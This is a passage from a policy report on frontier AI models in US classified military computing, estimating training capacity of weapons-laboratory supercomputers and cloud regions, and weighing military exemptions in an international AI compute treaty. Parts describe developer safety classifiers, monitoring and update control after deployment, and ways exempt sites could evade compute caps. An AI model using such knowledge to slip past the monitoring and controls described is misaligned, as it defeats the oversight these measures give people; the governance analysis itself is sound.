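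The contract clauses OpenAI has published deal with how the department may use the system and do not mention the cloud. OpenAI says the contract covers a cloud deployment, which may well be true, but outsiders have only its description. It has not named the cloud company or said who holds the weights. The restriction applies only to this agreement, not to OpenAI's separate arrangement with the weapons laboratories.

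OpenAI also says it runs and updates its own "safety stack", the safeguards around the model, including classifiers that screen requests and answers. The company says the arrangement lets it check independently that the department is respecting three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no direction of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as those a social credit system would make.

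The published wording is less strict than that list. The department may use the system for all lawful purposes. It may not let the system independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the clause does not prohibit this where those rules do not require human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to today's standards even if the rules later change. The published clauses cite a dated version of the directive on autonomous weapons, but their general reference to department policy has no date.

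Cleared OpenAI engineers work alongside the government's staff under the agreement, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says the researchers will help improve the systems over time, but does not say whether they read individual requests or can stop one. The engineers may spend more time building tools than checking how people use them. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher quoted by Biddle, said the contracts have engineers "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance and targeting.

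The model in the classified cloud may also differ from the public one. Contract papers in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) refer to "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security, with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the department say this wording came from a draft and is not in the final contract. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. The Intercept, which is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, also obtained the agreement of 27 February. That agreement has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text below it. The heading suggests that the military gets specially adapted models but doesn't show how they differ.

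In an update on 2 March, OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use its services without a new agreement. A classified region could therefore be running a model that some of the agencies sharing the region have no right to use.

### The agreements of May 2026 and the models they cover

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection (a start-up backed by Nvidia), Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to deploy AI on its Level 6 and Level 7 networks for "lawful operational use". Oracle joined the same day. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the companies included makers of closed models, suppliers of open-source models and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

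The announcement described what the department intended to do but not what it had already installed. The department gave no starting dates or sums, and Breaking Defense reported that some companies were still finalising their contracts. The department said that 1.3 million people had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, but that platform is unclassified, so the number does not show how much AI runs on classified data.

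Better evidence of use came in September, when Michael told reporters that people using Maven liked the newer ChatGPT versions "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. As the official defending the switch, he had an interest in saying so, but his remarks at least indicate that both replacements were in use.

The department's announcement lists companies but not models. Amazon named models in November 2025, when it announced its $50 billion plan for government computing. It also said it would provide its own Trainium chips and Nvidia hardware in its Secret and Top Secret regions and its unclassified government cloud.

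| Models | Developer in the May 2026 agreements (Levels 6 and 7) | Named in Amazon's plan for its Secret and Top Secret regions | Classified use that officials or reporters have described |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT models | Yes | No | In Maven by September 2026 |
| xAI's Grok | Yes, through SpaceX | No | In Maven by September 2026 |
| Google's Gemini | Yes | No | — |
| Anthropic's Claude | No | Yes | In Maven until its replacement in 2026 |
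| Amazon's Nova | Yes | Yes | — |
| Open-weight models | Yes, though the department did not name the models | Yes, but not by name | — |

Amazon published its list before the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic became public. The appeals court's ruling concerns that department's contracts, so Amazon might still offer Claude to another department in the same region. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

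Google's terms may be broader than OpenAI's. *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, a Reuters story published by CNA, cites a report by The Information that the department is allowed to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Without seeing the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether Google kept safeguards like those OpenAI describes.

### Who can update, monitor or withdraw a model

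At Los Alamos, the laboratory has to accept and install any new version of o3. In the Department of War's cloud, OpenAI says it can update its own classifiers after delivery. Each update still has to cross the air gap, so OpenAI needs cleared people inside and the cooperation of whoever runs the cloud. If OpenAI's account of the contract is right, it could tighten its safeguards for many military users at once.

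Other developers have less control after delivery. During its case against Anthropic, the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate ClaudeGov, its model for government customers, after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* similarly describes the court's reasoning that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could no longer access the model.

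OpenAI also claims more ability to monitor use in the cloud than it has described for Los Alamos. Its classifiers could detect a forbidden request there as soon as someone made it. OpenAI has not said whether an alert goes to its own cleared staff, to the department or to both. Staff who learned of a violation could not tell the public anything classified about it.

The cloud company could also observe usage, and Los Alamos has no equivalent observer. The company bills customers for what they use, so it has to record how many servers each customer used and for how long. These records can show the size of a job without showing its contents, although in a Secret or Top Secret region they may be classified.

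Developers and customers can both end an arrangement, but so far only the customer has publicly shown that it can do so on a large scale. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, but does not say whether it could then switch off the model itself or would have to ask the cloud company or the department to do it. Michael estimated that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models by 10 September, and the department expected to finish that month. Work in Maven had moved months earlier. Replacing o3 on Venado might take less time because it is a single installation on one machine, but the laboratory's scientists would have no closed model until another arrived.

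The appeals court's ruling also makes it riskier for a supplier to threaten to withdraw service. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the government could now treat a cloud company as a supply-chain risk for saying it would cut off service over an unpaid bill. Courts have not settled that question, but a developer that wanted to stop a use it considered dangerous would still have to weigh the chance of losing other government business.

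Developers have no role in running open-weight models, as is the case at Livermore. Michael described these models as a new effort for the department, part of his aim of never again depending on one supplier. In a rented region, the agency and the cloud company control such a model.

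## How much computing does each arrangement hold?

Venado would take about 18 years to repeat the largest AI training run with a published size estimate, and El Capitan would take about a year. Amazon plans 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for its government customers, which could repeat the run in about 18 days if all of it worked on the same job, but its layout prevents that. The cloud companies have not published how much computing their classified regions hold today.

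### How long a training run would take

The time comes from rearranging the formula for total FLOP:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved)

In September 2026, Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI computing, still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and newer models may well have used more. We assume that chips in a large run average 35 per cent of their peak speed, because they wait much of the time for data from memory and from each other.

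NVIDIA lists two peak 16-bit speeds for the Grace Hopper superchip in Venado, 1,979 and 990 trillion FLOP per second. The higher figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero that fall in a fixed pattern. Large training runs normally can't use sparsity, so 990 is the right figure. AMD lists a peak of 980.6 trillion without sparsity for the MI300A in El Capitan.

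Venado has 2,560 of these superchips. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026), an edition of the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists 11,340,000 cores for El Capitan. Each of its MI300A chips has 24 processor cores and 228 graphics units, and the ranking appears to count the graphics units as cores too. Dividing the total by 252 cores per chip gives exactly 45,000 chips. ScienceBlog's *El Capitan Supercomputer Dominates Three Global Rankings* puts the number of chips at "over 44,000", and using 44,000 would lengthen the run by about a week.

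For Venado, the calculation is:

- Peak speed: 2,560 × 990 × 10^12 = 2.53 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- Speed at 35 per cent of peak: 8.87 × 10^17 FLOP per second
- Time: 5 × 10^26 ÷ 8.87 × 10^17 = 5.64 × 10^8 seconds, or 17.9 years

The same steps give El Capitan a peak of 4.41 × 10^19 FLOP per second and a time of 375 days.

Amazon has not published a chip count for its planned capacity, so this estimate starts from electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, according to NVIDIA. Doubling that to 1.4 kilowatts allows for the chip's share of the server, the network and the cooling. At that rate, the planned 1.3 gigawatts would supply about 929,000 H100-equivalents, each with a 16-bit peak of 990 trillion FLOP per second. With that many chips, the run would take 18 days.

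The assumed share of peak and size of the run are especially open to doubt. The share of peak is least certain for El Capitan. In ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer*, Livermore's staff say they filled only half the space for network switches because their programs needed no more. Training a large model can demand more traffic between chips than that network was built for, so the table also shows figures for 20 per cent of peak. As for the size of the run, Epoch AI finds that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a leading run a year after Grok 4 might have needed 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

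| Site | H100-equivalents | 5 × 10^26 FLOP at 35% of peak | Same run at 20% | Run five times larger, at 35% | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2,560 | 18 years | 31 years | 89 years | 156 years |
| El Capitan | 44,600 | 1 year | 1.8 years | 5.1 years | 9 years |
| Amazon's planned government capacity, if pooled | 929,000 | 18 days | 31 days | 90 days | 157 days |
| Colossus 2, the largest commercial AI site | 1,475,000 | 11 days | 20 days | 57 days | 99 days |

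The Colossus 2 figure is Epoch AI's estimate for a site in Memphis that belongs to SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok. Every row assumes that the whole site is devoted to the training run and that no chip breaks down. However, all of these chips are twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, so a developer that managed to train entirely in 8-bit could halve the times.

### What the laboratories' machines could train

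A year is long for a training run, but it isn't out of the question. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because a developer that started later would have better chips and methods and could overtake the earlier one. The estimate's uncertainty range extends to 14 months, which includes El Capitan's 375 days. A weapons laboratory might also have reason to ignore the limit, because if an agreement held everyone else's models back, a model that took El Capitan a year could still be ahead when it was finished.

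Both machines could train models somewhat behind the frontier much sooner. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 35 per cent of peak performance, El Capitan could do that much computing in 12 days and Venado in seven months. El Capitan would need about 16 weeks to train Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, although Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for that model speculative.

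Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given result, by a factor of about three a year on Epoch AI's median estimate. At that rate, a year after Grok 4 came out, a laboratory with the best methods could have matched it with about four months of computing on El Capitan. Whether El Capitan is too small for frontier training therefore depends on the date and the target model.

These times cover only one successful run. Developers also spend compute on experiments, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts separately from training and from serving customers. A large site lets them try many ideas at once. In December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). El Capitan could do two or three.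 A laboratory that had to discover its own methods would be at a much greater disadvantage than one that received them from a commercial partner.

### What the 1.3 gigawatts could hold

Amazon's figure is for capacity it intends to add, with construction starting in 2026, so it doesn't measure how much computing the classified regions hold now. It also covers "AI and supercomputing", so some of the hardware might run simulations instead of AI.

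Amazon's planned spending suggests that AI chips will make up most of the planned capacity. Amazon has said it will spend up to $50 billion on 1.3 gigawatts, or up to about $38 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) estimates that New Carlisle, a site Amazon built for Anthropic, cost almost the same per megawatt, at $39.3 billion for 1,037 megawatts. Ordinary servers would normally cost much less per megawatt. This is only a rough check, since $50 billion is an upper limit and Amazon has not published a breakdown.

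The answer also depends on which chips Amazon chooses. New Carlisle uses about 1.27 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and Colossus 2 about 0.84, excluding cooling. With hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, 1.3 gigawatts would power 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the run would take 11 days. If the 1.3 gigawatts includes cooling and the hardware is only as efficient as New Carlisle's, the run would take closer to 20 days.

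How Amazon divides the capacity matters far more. It has not published how much will go to its Top Secret and Secret regions and how much to GovCloud, its unclassified cloud for government. Chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, which they cannot do across an air gap. No single run could use all 1.3 gigawatts, so the run would take longer than 18 days. If a tenth of the capacity went to one classified region, the run would take about 180 days there.

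At 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, though, a region would need only 62 megawatts, less than 5 per cent of the plan, to equal El Capitan. With about 85 megawatts, it could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in nine months. Amazon could put most of the new capacity in GovCloud and still have more AI computing in a single classified region than Livermore has in El Capitan, its largest machine. One of the existing regions may already have more.

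### Why the supercomputer ranking misleads

El Capitan is the second-fastest supercomputer in the world, behind LineShine in Shenzhen, on the November 2026 TOP500 list (TOP500, 2026). The list ranks machines by how fast they solve a very large set of equations using 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. Physics simulations often need that accuracy because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks need much less precision, so developers train them mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which AI chips do far faster.

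Chips differ in how much faster they run 16-bit arithmetic than 64-bit. At peak, the MI300A chips in El Capitan are eight times as fast at 16-bit, and the Grace Hopper superchips in Venado about 15 times. An MI300A is almost twice as fast as a Grace Hopper at 64-bit work but slightly slower at 16-bit. A ranking by 64-bit speed would therefore place an MI300A machine well above one with the same number of Grace Hopper chips, even though the two had nearly equal capacity for AI.

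LineShine is a more extreme case, because it has no GPUs. It leads TOP500's main list, which uses a 64-bit test, at 2.198 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 FLOP per second), against El Capitan's 1.809. In a separate TOP500 test that mixes lower-precision and 64-bit arithmetic, El Capitan ranks first at 16.7 exaflops and LineShine fourth at 7.92. LineShine ran only 3.6 times as fast in the mixed test as in the 64-bit one, while CHIE-4, a smaller SoftBank machine, ran 24.4 times as fast.

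An agreement that used scores from the main list would greatly underestimate a machine's capacity for AI training. Someone who put El Capitan's score of 1.809 exaflops into the training formula would conclude that the machine needed almost nine years for a Grok 4-sized run. The mixed-precision score is closer, but it still comes from solving equations rather than training a model. Negotiators would do better to count the chips and look up each type's peak speed at the precision AI developers use.

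The Top500 list also leaves out many large machines, because owners decide whether to submit results. According to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025), China's national laboratories and a leading American university centre boycott it. Colossus 2 is not in the top ten, though it has about 33 times El Capitan's capacity in H100-equivalents.

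### Power, and how quickly the gap has grown

El Capitan drew 29.7 megawatts during its ranking test. If cooling adds a fifth, as Epoch AI assumes for companies such as Google and Amazon, the total would be about 36 megawatts. Venado's GPU superchips draw at most a kilowatt each, or less than 2.6 megawatts together, though the rest of the machine also draws power.

Colossus 2 has 1,246 megawatts for its computing hardware alone, according to an estimate from the end of November 2026. That is 42 times what El Capitan drew. Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the newer estimate were too high by that factor, Colossus 2 would still have 30 times El Capitan's power.

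The difference was much smaller when El Capitan was new. In September 2024, a month before Livermore accepted the machine, the largest commercial AI site was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. El Capitan had about 45 per cent of that capacity, and it now has 3 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that private industry's AI machines had outpaced those of governments and universities.

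El Capitan is small compared with Colossus 2 because commercial sites are free to expand. If an agreement cut supervised sites to a few thousand chips, or closed them, an exempt machine with 45,000 chips could be among the largest still training models.

### Running a model takes far less

Venado would need 18 years to train a model of Grok 4's size, but it already runs o3 for three laboratories. Running a model first requires enough memory to hold its weights. Each of Venado's Grace Hopper superchips has at least 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 21 of them could hold the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model. Allowing 32 chips per copy, to leave room for users' conversations, Venado could hold 80 copies. El Capitan, whose chips have 128 gigabytes each, could hold more than a thousand.

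Speed is not much of an obstacle either. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters would therefore need about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. At only 10 per cent of its peak speed, Venado could produce about 127,000 tokens a second. If a long piece of reasoning takes 10,000 tokens, Venado could produce about a million such answers a day.

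Adapting a finished model also takes far less computing than training one from scratch. Fine-tuning, like other training, takes about three times as much computing per token as running the model, because it also requires calculating how to adjust each weight. Fine-tuning the same trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens, or several thousand books, would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Venado could do that in about two hours at 35 per cent of peak, or within a day at a tenth of that efficiency. A weapons laboratory could repeat the process many times with different secret data.

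The laboratory could also use many copies of a model for research, including research on AI. Some copies might write and test simulation programs while others tried new training methods on small models. Any improvement in training methods could then reduce the computing needed to train a larger model at another site, even if that site received none of the exempt chips.

A cap set near the size of a frontier training run would not cover any of this, because the fine-tuning example uses about one eighty-thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4, and running a finished model involves no training. Venado's size is reassuring if the other parties mainly fear that a rival will secretly build the next leading model, but much less so if they fear what weapons designers could do with a leading model that someone else has already trained.

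## Would an AI agreement exempt military computing at all?

An agreement would probably exempt some military computing, although the most detailed draft treaty on AI compute has no military exemption. Existing AI laws exclude defence altogether. A compromise would be to let each party name certain military sites and limit those sites to a fixed amount of compute. These three designs would treat Venado and a Top Secret cloud region very differently.

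### No exemption

The draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI smarter than people at every cognitive task. The United States and China would lead the coalition. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the compute behind Grok 4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not. Further training of models that exist when the treaty takes effect is limited to 10^23 FLOP.

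These rules apply to chips regardless of who owns them. Any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility, and the draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each would reach that limit, and a third would exceed it.

The drafters chose 16 chips partly because that many would take two years to reach the banned size. They assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, which is more optimistic than the 35 per cent of 16-bit peak used in the estimates for Grok 4. The table gives both.

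| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the ceiling | Time to 10^24 FLOP, 8-bit at 50% of peak | Time to 10^24 FLOP, 16-bit at 35% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster | 16 | 1 | 2 years | 5.7 years |
| Venado | 2,560 | 160 | 4.6 days | 13 days |
| El Capitan | 44,600 | 2,800 | 6 hours | 18 hours |

Venado is far too small to repeat the Grok 4 training run, but with a limit this low it could complete a forbidden run in less than two weeks. To avoid monitoring, Los Alamos would have to cut the machine to 16 of its 2,560 GPU superchips. Those 16 would have too little fast memory to hold one copy of a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter.

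Los Alamos could still run o3, because the draft bans large training runs but permits the use of existing models. It could also do some fine-tuning, since training a trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens would stay below the level that needs approval.

The run would pass 10^22 FLOP with two billion tokens. Los Alamos would then need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and it would have to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all the training code and data. If the data came from weapons tests, foreign officials would be reading Restricted Data. The draft includes some protections for classified training data, such as logging who sees it and forbidding inspectors to take data or storage devices away, but a nuclear power is unlikely to consider them enough.

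The technical body could authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. The draft doesn't mention military work among these activities. The United States and China could each veto an addition to the list, so the United States would need China's consent to a special allowance for Los Alamos.

The drafters' one concession to military secrecy is to allow more automated monitoring at sensitive sites and less physical access for foreign inspectors. They accept in their commentary that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that some military and intelligence data centres may exceed the ceiling without doing any AI work. They would still require confirmation that nobody was using those sites for dangerous AI work.

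Amazon could keep its Top Secret regions, since the draft lets large private data centres keep their locations and owners. But Amazon would have to register the AI chips in them, and it could not avoid this by dividing the chips among several buildings, because the draft counts buildings with a fast enough connection as one cluster. An intelligence agency that wanted to train a medium-sized model there would need the same two inspectors as Los Alamos, though even the support staff at these sites must be American citizens with clearances.

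### What other proposals say about military sites

Other work on verification is less definite. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and that treaties may have to regulate even very sensitive uses in detail. They assume this so that their methods will hold up under difficult conditions, not to recommend that states refuse an exemption.

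Harack and colleagues expect that, with about five years of serious effort, states could verify rules on what data centres compute. They are much more pessimistic about verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons, which move around and which armed forces guard closely. Negotiators who followed this reasoning might exempt drones and missiles from an agreement but include data centres. The agreement would then cover Venado and a Top Secret region, despite their military work.

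Baker and colleagues don't set a different threshold for military owners, but they suggest that raising the general threshold from thousands of chips to, for example, hundreds of thousands may be practical. At that level, the rules wouldn't cover Venado or El Capitan even without a military exemption, but a cloud region could grow large enough to be covered. The United States might therefore find it easier to argue for a high threshold than for special treatment of its weapons laboratories.

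*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that inspections may be politically difficult at data centres that run classified networks, and that monitoring military data centres could create security risks. It predicts that the danger from AI will outweigh these problems in most cases. It also recommends tracking AI chips rather than data centres in general, because most data centres have few or no AI chips. That could leave out a site such as Livermore's Lynx cluster, which appears to have no GPUs, but not Venado.

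### A declared and capped exemption

Under the second design, each party would list its exempt sites and accept a ceiling on their combined compute. The draft treaty includes a chip register and lighter inspection for sensitive sites, which are parts of this design, but it has no separate military allowance.

Arms-control treaties are closer models, because they limit military activity without ending it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to keep testing nuclear weapons underground, up to 150 kilotons per test. The START treaty of 1991 let each side deploy up to 6,000 warheads. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites both as precedents for numerical limits, but they are equally good precedents for allowing military computing up to a fixed amount.

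Suppose each party could exempt 50,000 H100-equivalents. Venado and El Capitan would together use about 47,200, leaving 2,800 to be shared among all the classified cloud regions and Mission and Vision, the two machines planned for Los Alamos. The laboratories and the intelligence agencies would have to compete for the allowance. Los Alamos could make room for a new machine by retiring an old one. Amazon would have to set aside particular chips as exempt, and its customers would lose the ability to rent as many as they liked, which is a large part of what they pay for.

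Whether other countries could tolerate 50,000 exempt chips depends on the limit for everyone else. At 35 per cent of peak speed, that many chips would need about 11 months for a training run the size of Grok 4's. If the agreement banned only runs larger than that, the exemption would add little risk at first. If it banned everything above 10^24 FLOP, the same chips could complete a forbidden run in 16 hours. A strict treaty would therefore have to limit the use of exempt chips as well as their number. It might let a laboratory run existing models and simulate weapons without intrusive inspection, but still ban large training runs there.

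The ceiling would also have to apply to each party's total, not to each site, because a party could split a training run across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, which could share a run that would otherwise need 100,000 chips in one place. Even if this added 30 per cent to the cost, a government intent on cheating could afford it. Air gaps would make this harder between classified sites, but a government could build a secure link between two sites it controlled.

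### Leaving national security out altogether

Existing law uses the third design. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under Article 2, this exclusion applies regardless of the type of organisation, so it covers a private contractor as much as a defence ministry. The Act does cover any use of the same system for civilian purposes or policing.

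The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States was among the first to sign. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. A government also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law and respect its democratic institutions.

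Neither text limits compute, and the AI Act does not govern an American weapons laboratory. But if negotiators copied this approach into a compute agreement, Venado would be exempt from the agreement's limits, declarations and inspections as long as it did only weapons work. Los Alamos could replace it with a machine a hundred times larger without having to explain why to the other parties.

In a cloud region, whether work was exempt would depend on the customer. Under the European wording, Amazon's ownership would not matter, but the agreement would still cover a civilian department's work, even if it ran on the same chips as an intelligence agency's. Under the Council of Europe's wording, the agreement would exempt the Army's work and cover the civilian department's, and the United States could choose whether to exempt the intelligence agency's.

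These laws are weaker precedents than they look. The European Union's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes national defence from its work. Both organisations would have had difficulty regulating military AI even if their members had wanted them to.

The two texts also have a different purpose from a limit on compute. They mainly protect people from harmful products and abuses of their rights, and excluding the Spanish army from the rules doesn't leave a job applicant in Spain any less protected from unfair hiring software. But a single excluded site with enough chips could defeat an agreement meant to stop anyone from training a certain kind of model.

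Two agreements of September 2026 leave open whether military computing would be exempt. According to the Associated Press, the accord that President Trump signed with six technology companies is a form of self-policing, with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks. As reported, neither agreement caps compute, so the negotiators did not have to decide whether to exempt the military's.

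### Whether a great power would sign without an exemption

The main argument for an exemption is that no great power would sign an agreement without one. This is a prediction, since no government has yet had to consider such a treaty, but there are good reasons to believe it. Without an exemption, a US president would have to let rivals monitor machines that simulate nuclear weapons, and two-thirds of the Senate would normally have to approve the treaty. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study.

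Shutting the machines down instead would make a different danger worse, because the United States relies partly on simulation to do without nuclear tests. If an AI treaty forced Livermore to switch off El Capitan, some officials would argue for resuming the tests.

Supporters of a treaty without exemptions can answer that great powers have accepted limits on their most important weapons before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they scrapped dozens of large warships. Under START, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their strategic weapons were and shared nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights.

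But START did not require either side to reveal how its warheads worked. Inspectors could learn what they needed about a missile from the outside, whereas finding out what a supercomputer is calculating would bring them much closer to the secret. The arms-control record is therefore better evidence that the United States might let foreign inspectors count the chips at Los Alamos than that it would let them examine the programs.

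A second answer is that governments would consider a strict treaty only if they were very frightened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes worldwide political will comparable to that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In that situation, the United States might worry more about a hidden military project in China than about Chinese inspectors in New Mexico. The drafters at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concede that neither government was nearly that worried in mid-2025. The prediction that states would demand an exemption is much harder to dismiss for a more modest agreement in calmer conditions.

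The laboratories may also need less than a full exemption. Los Alamos has announced only one use of a frontier company's model, running o3, and a strict treaty would already permit it. For simulations, the draft would let inspectors restrict the numerical precision at which chips operate. In principle, a machine locked to the 64-bit arithmetic that physics programs often need could keep simulating weapons but would be much worse at AI.

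The lock would not be enough by itself, because a run of 10^24 FLOP that took El Capitan 18 hours would still take only about six days at 64-bit speed. The same run would take more than six months on Venado, whose chips lose more speed, but the lock would also make o3 very slow for the scientists who depend on it. Los Alamos would probably resist the lock nearly as strongly as an inspection.

### Whether an exemption would defeat the limit

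An exemption is hardest to defend when it has no cap. A company could move a forbidden training run into a classified cloud region under a defence contract, and the government could keep enlarging the region without breaking the agreement. China would have the same right, and since neither side could see what the other was building, each would have reason to assume the worst and build more.

An exemption for military sites would also give governments a reason to move AI chips into those sites, where inspectors could no longer watch them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises against moving AI chips into military sites.

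An exemption would also make restrictions on research harder to enforce. The draft treaty would restrict research into training methods that need much less compute, and inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. Nobody would check this at an exempt laboratory. If its scientists found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, a cap on exempt chips would allow ten times as much training as the negotiators intended. The method might also leak, and clusters too small to monitor would then become more dangerous everywhere.

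Countries without nuclear weapons or large intelligence agencies might object that exempting military computing is unfair. According to the commentary on the draft, merely inspecting sensitive sites more lightly could weaken the agreement if other countries considered it unfair. A full exemption would be harder to defend, because it would most benefit the states with the most advanced AI.

Defenders of an exemption can point out that incomplete treaties have been useful. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect, and it still stopped the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from testing in the atmosphere. But the United States kept testing underground until 1992 and developed new warheads throughout. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout far more than it slowed weapons development.

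A blanket exclusion in an AI agreement could have a similar effect. It might end the largest commercial training runs, and any risks from releasing their products to the public, while frontier training continued at government sites. That would be worthwhile if the main danger is widespread misuse, but it would achieve little if the danger is that someone builds a system nobody can control.

Capping the exemption would address much of this objection, because the exempt sites could not grow without limit. Rivals would accept the cap only if they had reason to believe that no chips outside it were exempt, and that no company was using the exempt chips for work the agreement prohibited elsewhere.

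## Which is easier to fence off?

A weapons laboratory's supercomputer is easier to fence off than a classified cloud region. Its chips are in one machine that the government owns, whereas a cloud company buys the same kinds of chips for its classified and public businesses and decides how to divide them. The laboratory has less of an advantage in containing model weights, which fit on a pocket-sized drive, and almost none in containing results, because both kinds of site produce them for people elsewhere.

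Four things can cross the boundary of an exempt site:

- Chips cross it when the owner moves hardware in or out, or changes the status of a whole machine.
- Model weights cross it when somebody brings in a trained model or takes one out.
- Computing jobs cross it when somebody outside the exemption gets exempt chips to run a program for them.
- Results cross it when the output of exempt computing reaches people or machines outside. The output might be a simulation, a language model's answers or a better method of training.

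Chips and jobs do the most harm when they enter an exempt site, because the limits that applied to them outside no longer apply. The greatest harm from weights and results comes when they leave, since an ordinary data centre could then use the products of training that the agreement forbade it to do.

### A fixed machine in a known room

Venado's 2,560 GPU superchips would be hard to divert a few at a time. They are liquid-cooled parts of a Hewlett Packard Enterprise Cray EX supercomputer, so technicians would have to disconnect them from the cooling and find another machine built to take them. Scientists at three laboratories share Venado, and some of them would notice if it lost capacity.

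Moving the whole machine across a boundary is easier because nobody has to touch the chips. Los Alamos did this in 2025 when it moved Venado to a classified network.

Other scientists lost their access to Venado because of the move. In Nextgov/FCW's *Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch* (2024), Galen Shipman, a computer scientist at the laboratory, called the machine "a joint investment from both the weapons side of the house" and the science side. He expected it to serve both missions in the longer term. In its first year, researchers used it to study subjects including DNA, the treatment of disease and the resilience of the power grid. Vox does not name the projects that were cut off, but if Vision is the machine that will restore the lost capacity, those researchers may have to wait until 2028 to get all of it back.

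Los Alamos does not appear to have published the dollar cost of the move, but El Capitan allows a rough estimate of what the lost machine time can be worth. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that after its move, El Capitan needed six months of final preparation before entering classified production in September 2025. The machine cost $600 million, and Vox puts the useful life of a supercomputer at about three to five years. Six months would be worth between $60 million and $100 million if the machine did nothing else useful in that time. Venado is much smaller, so a similar delay there would have cost less.

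This expense would help an AI agreement, because a laboratory could not cheaply move a machine to the classified side for a month of forbidden training and then move it back. The scientists who lost access to the machine would also know that it had moved. Outsiders would still have trouble dating the move. Los Alamos described Venado's move as complete in August 2025, but Laskey's *At LANL AI Is The Future* reports that the laboratory's director told a town hall on 3 December that the machine "is being moved". That may be just loose phrasing, but a treaty would need a definite date.

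### El Capitan and Tuolumne

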